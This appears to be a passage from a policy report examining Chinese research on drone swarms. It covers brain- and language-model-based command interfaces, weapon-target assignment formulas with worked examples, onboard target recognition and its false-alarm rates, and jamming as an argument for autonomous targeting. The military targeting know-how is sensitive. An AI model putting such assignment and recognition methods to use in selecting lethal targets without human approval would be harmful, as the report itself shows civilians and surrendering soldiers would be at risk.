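Chinese researchers have also tried to read orders from the brain. In *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), mainly at Xi'an University of Technology, had eight people with no experience of such systems fly two 87-gram quadcopters indoors, working in pairs. Each person wore electrodes on the scalp. One partner's hand movements set the drones' direction and the other's set their formation. The six signals were a fist, a pointing finger and a thumbs-up with each hand. Looking at one of two patches that flickered at slightly different rates made the drones land or hover, because the brain's visual area responds at the rate of the flicker.

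In the flights, the program interpreted 160 of 180 commands correctly, or 88.89 percent. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would interpret all five commands in the test flight correctly only about 55 percent of the time. This average combines two kinds of input. In earlier trials without drones, the program recognized the flickering patches 99 percent of the time but the hand movements only 79 percent, and for one participant just 56 percent.

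Speed is also a problem, because each command took a six-second cycle of preparing, moving and resting, which limited a pair to 10 commands a minute. The participants actually moved their hands, and sensors picked up their muscle signals alongside their brain waves. A camera like the one at Kent State could have captured the same movements without electrodes.

The experiment showed that two people's signals can be combined into a larger set of commands than one person could give. But it used two people to control two drones, and none of the commands concerned a target, so it is a long way from controlling a swarm in combat. It also did not give anyone more control over targets or speed up tasking.

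Another line of brain research does apply to targeting. Li and colleagues cite a system from Tsinghua University and the University of California that combined several people's brain responses to detect objects in pictures. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, an improvement of 11 percent over one person. Having several people check each picture would strengthen human judgment but would require more staff per drone. However, a brain response of this kind shows only that a person has noticed something, so a weapon that fired on it would attack before anyone had decided to.

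### Spoken orders and language models

Speech is the richest of these channels because an operator can say almost anything, but it is also ambiguous, which Hu and colleagues call its main weakness. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are much better than older speech systems at interpreting what a speaker means, and several research teams now use them to turn ordinary sentences into plans for drones.

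*Chat with UAV* (2025), by researchers in Hangzhou and England, divides the job between two such programs. The first works out what the user wants and plans the tasks, and the second carries them out. In a user study, this made the interaction smoother and the drones more flexible. The system is intended for civilian uses such as farming, deliveries and aerial photography.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) applies the idea to a whole swarm. It starts from the premise that people under pressure are slow to turn an intention into detailed commands and make mistakes doing it. The model takes in voice and gestures, infers the intention, breaks it into subtasks and plans the mission. The paper describes this as turning the swarm from a passive tool into a "proactive partner".

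A language model has to fill the gaps in a vague order, as would the planning software proposed in *PLA Daily*. Misinterpreting the operator's intention usually delays a rescue, but in an attack it could determine who dies. The older interfaces left less room for this error because the operator had to choose "search" or "attack" from a menu. With a language model, she can word her orders more freely, but the model can end up making a decision that she used to make.

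*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the operator writes one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire", and one to five drones carry out the search. The system reports the location of each fire or other incident, along with the camera images that led the software to report it. It also predicts how long a mission will take with a given number of drones, so that the operator can decide how many to send. The researchers tested the system without human participants and treat its benefits for operators as hypotheses.

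A military version could send the operator pictures of each suspected launcher and wait for a decision. Of all these designs, it would come closest to giving a person more say over targets, because the operator would see the evidence for each proposed target and could reject it. Reviewing each target would still take 10 seconds, but the operator would have more time for reviews. Giving 200 drones separate orders at five seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, while commanding them all with a single sentence takes a few seconds. The army could use the time saved to examine about 100 targets, or it could use it to attack sooner.

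## How a swarm divides targets among its drones

When a swarm attacks several targets at once, a person or a program must decide which drone goes to which target. Engineers call this target assignment, or the weapon-target assignment problem. The calculation starts from a list of targets, each with a number for its value.

*Distributed Marginal Return*, a paper on a decentralized method, traces the standard version to early work that set out to minimize the expected value of the targets still standing after the attack. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

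*S* = Σ *V*ⱼ Π (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

*V*ⱼ is the value of target *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that drone *i* destroys it. The product covers every drone sent to that target, and the sum covers all the targets. Each drone attacks only one target. If two drones attack a target and each has a 50 percent chance of destroying it, the target's chance of surviving is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. A target that gets no drone keeps its full value.

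*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) explains the product in the formula as the chance that a target survives several independent shots. Shots from drones that run the same software may not be independent, in which case the second drone lowers that chance by less than the formula predicts.

### Three drones and two targets

Suppose three drones attack targets A and B, and each drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying the target it attacks. A is worth 10. The table shows the expected surviving value for each way of splitting the drones, first with B worth 4 and then with B worth 12.

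| Drones sent to A and B | Surviving value if B is worth 4 | Surviving value if B is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 5.25 | 13.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

If B is worth 4, the best split is two drones for A and one for B, but if B is worth 12, the best split is one for A and two for B. An officer can therefore redirect the attack by changing that one number, without assigning a target to any drone.

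Whoever estimates the drones' chances also influences the split. If B is still worth 4 but each drone has a 90 percent chance against A, one drone is nearly enough for A, and the best split is again one drone for A and two for B. An engineer who updates the estimate after a test flight may not realize that the change sends another drone to B.

Giving a target a low value also does little to protect it. If the officer values B at only 2 and the chances are again 50 percent, all three drones go to A. But if a fourth drone joins, the best plan sends it to B, because the first three will probably destroy A.

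### Searching for a good plan from the center

Three drones can be assigned to two targets in only eight ways, so a computer can check them all. With 20 drones and 10 targets, there are 100 billion billion ways. According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* reports that assigning 200 weapons to 200 targets takes several tens of minutes or more. In combat, the assignment typically has to be ready within a few seconds, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025). Engineers therefore settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

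In central optimization, one computer collects all the data and searches for such a plan. Chinese engineers often use genetic algorithms, which start with many candidate plans, then repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. The 2025 paper runs a search of this general kind on graphics processors. On one standard mathematical test, which did not involve weapons, the search took about 10 seconds, while five other methods took 18 to 651 seconds.

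That paper's weapons model aims to leave few targets standing and to use few weapons. These goals conflict, so somebody has to decide how many drones a target is worth. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes one way to do this, which is to give each weapon a cost and count it against the damage. In the example with B worth 4, the third drone reduces the surviving value by 2. If a drone costs 2.2 on the same scale, that reduction is less than the drone's cost, so the best plan sends two drones to A, keeps the third at home and leaves B alone.

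Central planning makes it easy to involve an officer, because she can review a single plan before the drones carry it out, but the center remains a weak point.

### Auctions among the drones

In an auction, the drones divide the targets by bidding for them. A drone's bid can be the amount by which it would reduce the surviving value. With A worth 10 and B worth 4, the first drone would reduce that value by 5 at A or 2 at B, so it takes A. The second would reduce it by 2.5 at A or 2 at B, so it also takes A. The third would reduce it by 1.25 at A or 2 at B, so it takes B. The drones have found the best split without checking all eight possible assignments, although in larger cases an auction can miss the best plan.

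In *Multi-UAV Task Assignment for Grouped Tasks Based on Distribution Auction Algorithm*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2018) developed an auction that assigns tasks, grouped by type, to drones with different abilities. In the first version, the drones kept the bids in a shared store. In a later version, the drones agreed on the highest bids among themselves, without the store. This resembles the consensus rule for headings, except that the drones settle on the maximum instead of the average. Xu and colleagues found in simulation that the method worked and that the bidding settled on a result.

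The drones need working radio links to agree on targets. Suppose the third drone in the example loses contact before it receives the message that the other two have taken A. It still calculates that attacking A would cut the surviving value by 5, so it goes to A as well, and no drone attacks B. The surviving value rises from 4.5 to 5.25. This is a modest loss of efficiency, and it puts no new target at risk, because A and B were both on the list from the start.

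A drone cannot bid sensibly for a target without knowing how far it has to fly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), at a flight-control institute of AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer, addressed this problem in *Task allocation of multiple UAVs considering cooperative route planning*. Their drones estimate the routes between tasks while bidding, taking no-fly zones and threats into account, and a second program improves the order in which each drone does its tasks. In their simulations, the method divided several types of task efficiently and spread the work evenly.

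### The wolf-pack flight of 2018

A third family of methods is based on animal behavior. Duan Haibin's group at Beihang University used wolves as a model for dividing up tasks, while its work on bird flocks deals mainly with formation and control. Most assignment research stops at simulation, but this group also tested its method in flight.

Duan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *2018年无人机领域热点评述* ("Review of notable drone developments in 2018"), report that their own group completed a flight test of wolf-based task allocation in May 2018, in which the drones used a distributed strategy. The review does not give the number of drones or targets, compare the result with another method, or mention a weapon.

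In their list of Chinese swarm tests, Zhao and colleagues credit the wolf-pack flight with target assignment, tracking and encirclement. That may be too generous, because Duan and colleagues mention those three tasks in connection with the group's outdoor flights in general and attribute only task allocation to the test in May. The flight is evidence that the method can run on real aircraft, but not that it divides targets better than an auction would or that it works against an enemy.

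The group published the method in a three-page paper, *Unmanned aerial systems coordinate target allocation based on wolf behaviors* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The paper cites research on wolves, including a study which found in computer simulations that pack hunting can emerge from simple rules. It also cites weapons research, including a 2001 American paper on dividing tasks among munitions that search a wide area. China's National Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funding body, supported the work.

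A 2020 Beihang patent filing, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster dynamic task allocation method*, simulates five drones that have ten minutes to search an unknown area of 20 by 20 kilometers and attack what they find there. The program places ten moving targets at random. With twice as many targets as drones, the swarm cannot assign them all in one round and has to keep revising its plan as it finds more. *Task Assignment of UAV Swarm Based on Wolf Pack Algorithm*, a paper also from Beihang, appeared in November 2020.

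The patent's example places targets at random, so nobody knows before takeoff where they are. A person could control the choice of targets only by describing in advance what counts as one, or by judging each one when a drone finds it. In the three-drone example, by contrast, an officer could have inspected A and B before the attack.

### Drones that change sides

A newer approach uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Jiang, Ma and Xue, 2025) treats each drone as a player that can join the group working on one task or join no group. A drone's payoff is the amount by which its group's score would fall if the drone left.

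A drone changes groups when it would contribute more elsewhere. Because its payoff equals its contribution, a move that raises its payoff also raises the swarm's total score. The drones can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, so the moves must eventually stop. The drones have then reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no drone can raise its payoff by changing groups while the others stay where they are.

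An equilibrium can be a poor assignment of targets. Suppose two drones attack two targets worth 10 each. Each drone has a 90 percent chance of destroying one target and a 60 percent chance of destroying the other, and each is better against a different target. If both start on their worse targets, the expected surviving value is 8. If one drone switches alone, both attack the same target and the expected surviving value rises to 10.4, so neither switches. If they swap targets, it falls to 2.

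Jiang and colleagues' program therefore swaps two drones when the moves stop, lets the swarm settle again, and keeps the better of the two results. It is more likely to pick drones that contribute little. This improves the plan but does not guarantee the best one.

The full model is much more realistic than the basic formula. Each task has a location, an earliest start, a deadline and the resources it needs. A task can't begin until all the drones in the group have arrived. The score counts the energy the drones use flying and hovering, and penalizes sending more resources than a task requires.

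If a drone breaks down, the others adjust the existing plan instead of starting over. In doing so, they use straight-line distance instead of the energy needed for the flight, which takes longer to calculate. Jiang and colleagues report that the method was effective in simulations of several scenarios and fast enough to use in real time.

### Where people enter the calculation

The most direct way to control an attack is to control the target list. If an officer has approved every object on it, the drones can bid for targets, swap them and change groups without hitting anything she has not approved. Target assignment then determines only which drone attacks each target and, when there are too few drones, which approved targets are left alone.

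Jiang and colleagues start with a given list of tasks and do not say where it comes from. In a real swarm, it could come from an officer or from software that recognizes objects in the drones' camera images. The officer's role would depend on which it was, though the rest of the calculation would be the same. If the software misidentified a bus as a launcher, it would give the bus a launcher's value, and the assignment method would send drones to it on that basis.

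People also influence how targets are divided through the values they set. In Jiang and colleagues' model, these values are weights for the different resources. For a task that needs far more attack resources than anything else, they suggest raising the weight for attack resources so that drones carrying them get priority. A commander could reasonably make this tactical choice, but the weight is in a table with the settings for energy and surplus resources, which an engineer is more likely to fill in.

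Duan and colleagues date CETC's contest for fully autonomous swarms to June 2018 and say the air force hosted it. The contest shows how far values set in advance can replace orders during flight. A team could write the penalty for hitting a decoy into its software as a value before takeoff, and nobody would then have to steer a drone toward a real target.

A penalty is weaker than a prohibition, however. Suppose a launcher worth 10 stands next to a clinic, and the officer has set a penalty of 20 for destroying the clinic. If a strike has a 50 percent chance of destroying the launcher and a 20 percent chance of destroying the clinic, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 4, so the program strikes. If the officer had prohibited attacks in the area around the clinic, the program would not have struck, no matter how valuable the launcher was.

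The no-fly zones in the auction by Wang and colleagues are prohibitions of this kind, but they apply only to routes. To protect a clinic, an army would also need a map of the places drones may not strike.

The last point where a person can step in is between the finished plan and the attack. Approving the plan at this point is difficult because it keeps changing. In the example with B worth 4, the officer approves two drones for A and one for B. If the enemy then shoots down one of the drones heading for A, the best plan is to send both remaining drones to A, so the drone heading for B turns around, even though she never approved sending it to A. If every change needs her consent, she will soon be spending her time on decisions that hardly matter, since she has already judged A to be a legitimate target. It makes more sense for her to approve the targets rather than the pairing of drones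 with targets, and for the software to need her approval again only to add a target.

### Papers that mention no human

Jiang and colleagues' model contains no human operator. They may be assuming that the swarm will act without human approval, or they may have left the operator out to simplify the model, because an operator makes no difference to the mathematics they are studying.

Some of the evidence suggests that researchers assume the swarm will be fully autonomous. Jiang and colleagues calculate a drone's energy use in detail, including the energy it burns while hovering until the rest of its group arrives, but they include no time for an officer to approve. An army that meant to require approval would want to know the effects of that delay, since a target may move or a deadline may pass.

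Work that covers more of the attack also leaves people out. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *非完全信息下无人机集群对抗研究综述* ("Review of drone swarm combat under incomplete information"), divide swarm combat into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intentions, planning tasks and deciding how to maneuver. Human approval is not one of the four parts. Duan and colleagues describe drone control as moving from remote control toward cooperation between people and machines, "and even" fully autonomous control.

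There is also good evidence that the missing approval step is a simplification. Jiang and colleagues class both attack and rescue as tasks that use up what a drone carries, and their equations are identical for both. The same equations apply to dropping life rafts, so the missing step can hardly be a position on killing. Duan's preface to a collection of swarm-control papers in the same journal lists disaster relief, deliveries and crop protection as uses alongside military reconnaissance. The standard formula has no operator either, including in the paper on protecting critical infrastructure. Leaving out the operator is therefore normal in this kind of mathematics and is weak evidence about Chinese military thinking in particular.

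The same engineering community does mention human operators when it describes real flights. Duan and colleagues write that NUDT's January 2018 test with more than 20 drones verified technologies including supervision of the swarm by very few operators. They also quote Fan Bangkui, a drone specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who describes drones as having no people on the platform but people in the system.

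Simplification is the more likely explanation for papers that deal only with assignment, because their calculation begins after somebody or something has drawn up the target list. It is less convincing for the Beihang patent, whose simulated drones find their own targets and attack them within the same ten minutes. Even in that example, an officer who took ten seconds per target could judge all ten in 100 seconds, a sixth of the time available, provided the targets didn't all appear at once and her radio link held.

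Neither interpretation establishes how a finished weapon would behave. If a model has no approval step, software written from it will not wait for approval. Engineers who put that software on an armed drone would have to add the step.

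## Target recognition on board the drone

When no officer has drawn up a target list, software on the drones has to tell launchers from buses. Engineers call this automatic target recognition, and it involves up to four tasks. Detection finds something in the image that might matter and draws a box around it. Classification gives the box a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Tracking follows the box from frame to frame so that the software doesn't count a moving truck more than once. In a swarm, the software may also compare images from different drones to determine whether they show the same truck.

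Targets on the ground are harder to recognize than targets in the air. In *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms*, Huang, Zhang and Weng (2025) explain that an aircraft usually has a fairly plain sky behind it, while a vehicle on the ground may be camouflaged or partly hidden among buildings, plants and shadows. They reprint results from a 2021 competition on pictures taken by drones, in which the best program scored 39.4 out of 100. This is not the percentage of labels that were right, because the score also depends on how precisely the program draws boxes around the targets. With a looser rule for the boxes, the same program scored 65.3.

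A small drone also has little computing power, which can make recognition less accurate. In an NUDT experiment, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*CARNet*, 2026) matched vehicles and pedestrians between the views of two drones. When they replaced the part of the program that analyzes the pictures with one that needs about 4 percent as much computation, the matching score fell from 40.8 to 29.3 out of 100.

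### Who confirms the target of a loitering munition

*Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition* (2025), by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at a CETC institute, reports that Chinese army units have the CH-901 and FH-901 loitering munitions and that China has exported both. An article carried by the China Aerospace Studies Institute cites a display at Beijing's military museum as confirmation that the CH-901 is in service. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also write that the CM and Feidao series can launch dozens of munitions at a time. The Feidao-5 weighs 4.8 kilograms, flies for 55 minutes and costs about $10,000.

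In the few descriptions of how people use these weapons, a person or another drone finds the target. In a company video described by Asia Times, controllers guide an FH-901 onto the top of a tank. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes a small scout drone that detects and tracks a target and passes the data to a CH-901. The scout's operator could confirm the target on a screen before the munition arrives, but T2COM does not say that this step is required.

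Zhang, Zhou and colleagues write that an operator still has to step in "in most cases" because the munitions have limited ability to make their own decisions in complex surroundings. They list this as a technical bottleneck because it keeps large swarms from making full use of their numbers. Ideally, they want a munition to search, tell friend from foe and attack several targets on its own. They also want to automate the flying so that operators can concentrate on finding and recognizing targets, and to make human intervention simple, safe and reliable. These aims are compatible if operators are meant to keep recognizing targets in the next generation of weapons and the munitions are meant to take over in a later one. In that case, these designers hope to eventually make the human confirmation used in current weapons unnecessary.

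When manufacturers claim "image recognition," they may mean only that the guidance system stays locked on a target during the final dive, and a person may have picked that target.

*Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* describes a simulation in which loitering munitions attack moving, well-defended ground targets without communications, so no operator can confirm the targets. Each munition recognizes targets with its own camera, assesses the damage from earlier hits and decides whether to continue its attack. It checks the target again just before impact, which saves ammunition if the target is already destroyed. In the simulation, the munitions destroyed their targets completely and wasted fewer shots.

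Huang and colleagues list final confirmation by a human in the loop as a strength of foreign systems, mainly American ones. They don't list it in the Chinese column of their table, where they instead praise fast engineering and civilian uses such as power-line inspection. This is weak evidence about Chinese weapons, because the table compares engineering traditions, not rules for attack. But it suggests that Huang and colleagues did not think Chinese developers were known for human confirmation.

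### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Procurement notices are better evidence of what the military wants than journal articles are. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was already interested in recognition in 2020, when target recognition in autonomous vehicles was one of the main uses of AI in its contracts, according to CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning*.

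Most of the targeting requests in the 2026 study are for help finding, identifying and tracking targets. For ground targets, the PLA wanted software that combines satellite pictures, video and other sensor data, removes background clutter, and helps missiles distinguish targets from it. One request was for "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel", and another was for combining the tracks of targets filmed from several viewpoints. A few were for ways to assess strike damage, including from drone pictures.

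Probasco and colleagues mention a request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, but they do not report who would approve strikes. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their report covers sensing better than it covers autonomous weapons.

The notices show demand, but Probasco and colleagues could not determine whether any supplier delivered something that worked. Many of the notices were for small sums and had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapon system. Other researchers can't easily check the examples because the notices are no longer online.

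The notices in the study that set strict error limits concern guarding bases. One called for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97 percent accuracy in identifying a face from the side. The study gives no comparable limit for targeting software, though the PLA may have set one in classified documents or in notices the study does not describe. If it did not, a supplier could meet a targeting request without proving how often its software mistakes a bus for a launcher.

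### A test with camouflage and decoys

In the most relevant recent test, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Fuzhou University put three kinds of camera on a drone, as described in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. One camera records 25 narrow bands of light, mostly near-infrared, which can reveal what a surface is made of. A polarization camera records how surfaces reflect light, and a thermal camera records heat. The drone photographed metal tanks and missile vehicles, plastic versions of both that stood in for decoys, and a jeep. It photographed them among plants, in woodland, on bare ground and near buildings.

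The vehicles were tiny in the pictures. The jeep covered about 0.014 percent of the polarization picture, or about 700 pixels at the camera's full resolution, roughly the area of a square 26 pixels wide.

Each of the three cameras has its own recognition program. The system accepts a detection if at least two programs report the same kind of vehicle in the same place, or if one program reports a vehicle with very high confidence. The table compares this voting method with each camera alone and with DEYOLO, an existing method that merges the images before identifying vehicles.

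| Method | Reports that were correct | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera alone | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| Multispectral camera alone | 92.3% | 58.6% |
| Polarization camera alone | 91.7% | 61.6% |
| Vote among all three | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| DEYOLO | 96.9% | 48.7% |

The figures from Wang, Lin and colleagues support their conclusion that voting reduces missed targets, but not their conclusion that it also reduces false alarms. The system's reports after voting were correct slightly less often than those from the multispectral or polarization camera alone. Voting let the system accept weak sightings that a second camera supported, so it found more vehicles, though it still missed about three in ten.

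In the last two rows, for every 100 targets, the vote finds about 70 and raises about eight false alarms, while DEYOLO finds about 49 and raises fewer than two. Whoever picks the method for an army, or sets how confident a program must be before it reports a target, is deciding how many false alarms to accept in exchange for finding more targets.

Each camera had its own weaknesses. In one example, the thermal camera missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little infrared radiation. In woodland, the multispectral camera reported plastic tanks that weren't there. The overall figures do not show how often the system mistook a plastic tank for a metal one, which is the mistake decoys are meant to cause.

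The Fuzhou system took 16 milliseconds to process each set of pictures on the drone's own computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. NVIDIA rates the fastest version of that computer at 275 trillion operations per second. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues put the chips in the newest generation of loitering munitions worldwide at more than 4 trillion. The comparison is rough because chip makers count operations in different ways, but a cheap munition may not be able to run the system as fast or carry its cameras.

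### Ten targets among 200 objects

Even accurate software produces many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a swarm searches an area with 200 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers and 190 are trucks, buses and farm machines. The software finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 9.5 other objects. If the drones attack everything the software flags, about half the attacks hit the wrong thing.

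The share of reports that are correct depends on how common the targets are. If 100 of the 200 objects were launchers, the same software would produce 95 correct reports and five wrong ones. If two were launchers, it would produce about two correct reports and ten wrong ones.

The Fuzhou figures have the same weakness, because the pictures average about one target each. In 100 such pictures, the system finds about 70 vehicles and raises about eight false alarms. If a drone on patrol took 100 pictures containing only five targets in total, and the rate of false alarms per picture stayed the same, it would find three or four of the targets and still raise about eight false alarms. The share of correct reports would fall from 90 percent to about 30 percent.

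A person could correct many of these mistakes quickly. In the example with 10 launchers, an officer who takes ten seconds per object could check all 19 flagged objects in just over three minutes. The check helps only if she can see something the software missed, such as passengers getting off the bus.

An army could also demand better software, but proving that it is better takes a lot of testing. *When Weak Reports Matter (2026)*, a paper on detecting drones by radio, shows that a system that raises no false alarm in 64 empty scenes may still have a false-alarm rate of up to 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By the same calculation, an army would have to test recognition software on about 600 harmless objects without a single mistake to show that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.5 percent of such objects. Even at that rate, the software would flag about one of the 190 harmless objects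 in the example.

### When several drones agree

The swarm could attack only objects that two drones have flagged separately. The benefit depends on whether the drones make the same mistakes.

| Rule for the 200 objects | Launchers flagged | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One drone decides | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Two drones must agree, and their errors are independent | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Two drones must agree, and their errors are identical | 9.5 | 9.5 |

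Results for real swarms will usually fall between the last two rows. Two drones that see a truck from different sides can correct mistakes caused by glare, a tree or a bad angle, but not those caused by blind spots in a model they share. If the second drone repeats four out of five of the first one's false alarms, almost eight harmless objects remain on the list.

Requiring drones to agree on a target also rules out many real targets when the software often misses them. If each of two drones finds 70 percent of the targets and their misses are independent, both drones find a given target only 49 percent of the time.

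Cooperation between drones looks less effective in the NUDT experiment than in CETC's claims of September 2026, which Liang reported. A single drone scored 23.5 out of 100 for detecting and classifying objects, and the new method for combining two drones' views raised the score to 25.2. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tried eight other ways of combining the views, and six did worse than a single drone.

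One reason is that the drones have trouble telling which objects in their two pictures are the same. Only 57 percent of the new method's matches were correct, and it found 49 percent of the true matches. If it links a bus in one picture to a truck in the other, the combined evidence won't accurately describe either vehicle. Cooperation helped more when the drones' own software was weak, raising the score from 18.4 to 24.2 with an older, lighter detection program. That is encouraging for small drones, although the experiments ran on desktop graphics cards. The method cannot recover a target that the detection program has missed.

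Using different sensors should make errors more independent than using more drones with the same camera. Wang, Lin and colleagues based their vote on this assumption, since paint that hides a vehicle from one camera may not hide it from another. But the scene can mislead several sensors at once. *When Weak Reports Matter* describes radio signals that bounce off a flat surface and make a drone appear where there is none, so several receiving stations report the same false position.

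An enemy can also create shared errors on purpose. *VFACamou (2026)* presents a method for designing clothing patterns that hide people from drones' recognition software. The patterns significantly reduced detection by several widely used programs, so installing different software on each drone may not be enough to prevent shared errors.

### Civilians and surrendering soldiers

The law of war protects civilians and surrendering soldiers, so a weapon that selects targets has to recognize both or leave the decision to somebody who can. The Chinese engineering work discussed here hardly addresses how to recognize either group.

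All five classes in the Fuzhou test are camouflaged vehicles. A delivery truck would count as background, so wrongly flagging one would affect the score the same way as wrongly flagging a bush. The NUDT data, by contrast, have no classes for military vehicles or soldiers, only for cars, buses, vans, trucks, tricycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Software trained on this data can label someone a pedestrian but cannot determine whether that person is a combatant.

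These omissions prove little by themselves, because both papers test a narrow technique. The article by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues is more revealing because it covers the whole weapon, from the wings to its use in cities, yet never mentions civilians or surrender. Their ideal munition sorts targets into friend and foe, with no category for people who are neither. They also describe munitions with through-wall radar that locates targets inside buildings, but do not discuss who else might be inside.

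Probasco and colleagues likewise report no request for software that tells civilians from soldiers. They describe only a selection of the notices, so the PLA may have asked for such software elsewhere. The request to "de-camouflage" personnel shows that the PLA wants software to find people as well as vehicles.

Surrender is the harder case because a soldier who gives up looks much the same as he did a minute earlier. The software would have to recognize an action, such as raising his hands or laying down a rifle. If the jeep in the Fuzhou pictures is about four meters long and two meters wide, one meter spans about nine pixels, and a standing man seen from above is about five pixels across. No software could reliably make out his hands at that size. A drone that flew lower would take more detailed pictures, but its software would still need training pictures of people surrendering and a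 rule for breaking off the attack.

The simulated munitions that operate without communications already examine the target again just before impact. Their designers could add a check for signs of surrender at that point, but the published abstract mentions only damage and where to aim.

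## Jamming as an argument for autonomy

Those simulated munitions cannot receive an operator's approval, because their designers assume that no message gets through. Militaries use the term "electromagnetic denial" for jamming or deception that cuts a drone off from its operator, its neighbors or satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, while deception sends the drone a false signal, such as one that gives it the wrong position.

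Chinese authors argue that a swarm must be able to operate autonomously because a capable enemy will jam the radio links, and a swarm that depends on them will fail. The war in Ukraine has given them evidence that jamming works. Ditter summarizes a 2023 article in a magazine of the state arms maker NORINCO about a Russian jamming gun that blocks mobile-phone signals and four satellite navigation systems, including China's own BeiDou. According to DroneXL, Russian jamming at first stopped 90 percent of Ukrainian drones. Zhang and Wang warn that a centralized swarm can no longer fight once it loses its link to the ground. PLA-linked authors paraphrased by Chen and Xu conclude that aircraft on a highly contested battlefield need to perceive and understand their surroundings by themselves.

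"Carry on alone" could mean that the drones keep flying, keep cooperating, or start choosing what to attack. Jamming is a much stronger argument for the first two than for the third.

### The 13 drones in Syria

Zhang and Wang's main example of a swarm that failed is the 2018 attack on a Russian air base in Syria. They blame "opposition" forces and treat the attack as a warning. But a 2022 article in the Chinese magazine *Space Exploration*, which Ditter cites, attributes it to the Islamic State and says it "set a practical precedent" for using small drones to find and fix targets.

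Even by Zhang and Wang's account, jamming explains only part of the defeat. If electronic warfare brought down the six drones that the Russians captured, and gunfire or missiles destroyed the other seven, more than half of the drones might have been lost even if jamming had not affected them.

The target of the Syrian attack was an air base, which doesn't move, and the attackers knew its location before takeoff. To reach it without radio or satellite signals, a drone would have needed another way to work out its position, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map, but it would not have needed to choose a target. The attack is therefore a reason to improve navigation, and it has no bearing on whether a swarm should pick its own targets.

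### What developers say their drones can do

Xiang Xiaojia's group at NUDT has made the best-known Chinese claim about resisting jamming. When state television showed the university's 200-drone test in January 2026, Xiang said the group had developed an "autonomous anti-jamming algorithm" and tested it under electromagnetic interference. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), he said drones under interference could still plan their own flight paths and carry out coverage searches (dividing up an area and sweeping all of it), but he did not mention choosing targets.

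A headline in Tom's Hardware, an American technology site, went further and described the drones as cooperating "even after losing communication with operator". That may be true, but Xiang's quoted words cover only interference, which is different from complete loss of contact. He also credited the swarm's cooperation to "interconnection", so some of its links presumably have to survive. The reports do not specify which links the testers jammed, how strongly, or how many drones were flying. Zhao and colleagues also note that swarm tests lack clear standards, so "tested under interference" has no agreed meaning from which to infer these details.

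In March 2026, CETC engineer Zhang Wei spoke about drones losing all contact. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quotes CETC's engineers as claiming that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford treats this as an existing capability, but in the Chinese text from CCTV's military channel, Zhang introduces it with the words "the goal is". CETC's own assessment that September fits the Chinese wording better, since it still listed resistance to jamming among its research priorities.

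Zhang listed three aims in that interview: drones that understand their teammates' intentions without communicating, drones that navigate without satellites, and large mixed groups that operate with no human control and "call the shots themselves". The first two would counter jamming. A swarm could achieve both and still attack only targets an officer had approved, which may be why Zhang listed full autonomy separately.

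### How much a jammer cuts off

Jamming rarely cuts a link completely. How much it degrades the link depends on distance, terrain, frequency and the jammer's power. *Information Elastic Adaptation Method for Unmanned Systems Based on Communication Quality Assessment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from CETC's 54th Research Institute, describes a way to adapt what an unmanned system sends to the quality of its link. The method estimates that quality from signal strength, noise and errors, and predicts how it will change.

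A swarm's drones may need only a small amount of usable spectrum to communicate with each other. Suppose each of 20 drones reports its position, heading and task in 500-bit messages four times a second. The swarm then sends 40,000 bits per second, about 2 percent of the data rate of a single video feed at 2 million bits per second. American tests support the general idea. The security news site OODA Loop quotes DARPA as saying that its drones shared information and made coordinated decisions "with minimal communication", using short bursts that got through despite jamming.

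Jamming can also cut drones off from their operator without cutting them off from each other, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone's neighbor is 200 meters away and its operator is 20 kilometers away, the neighbor's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger, assuming equal transmitters and antennas.

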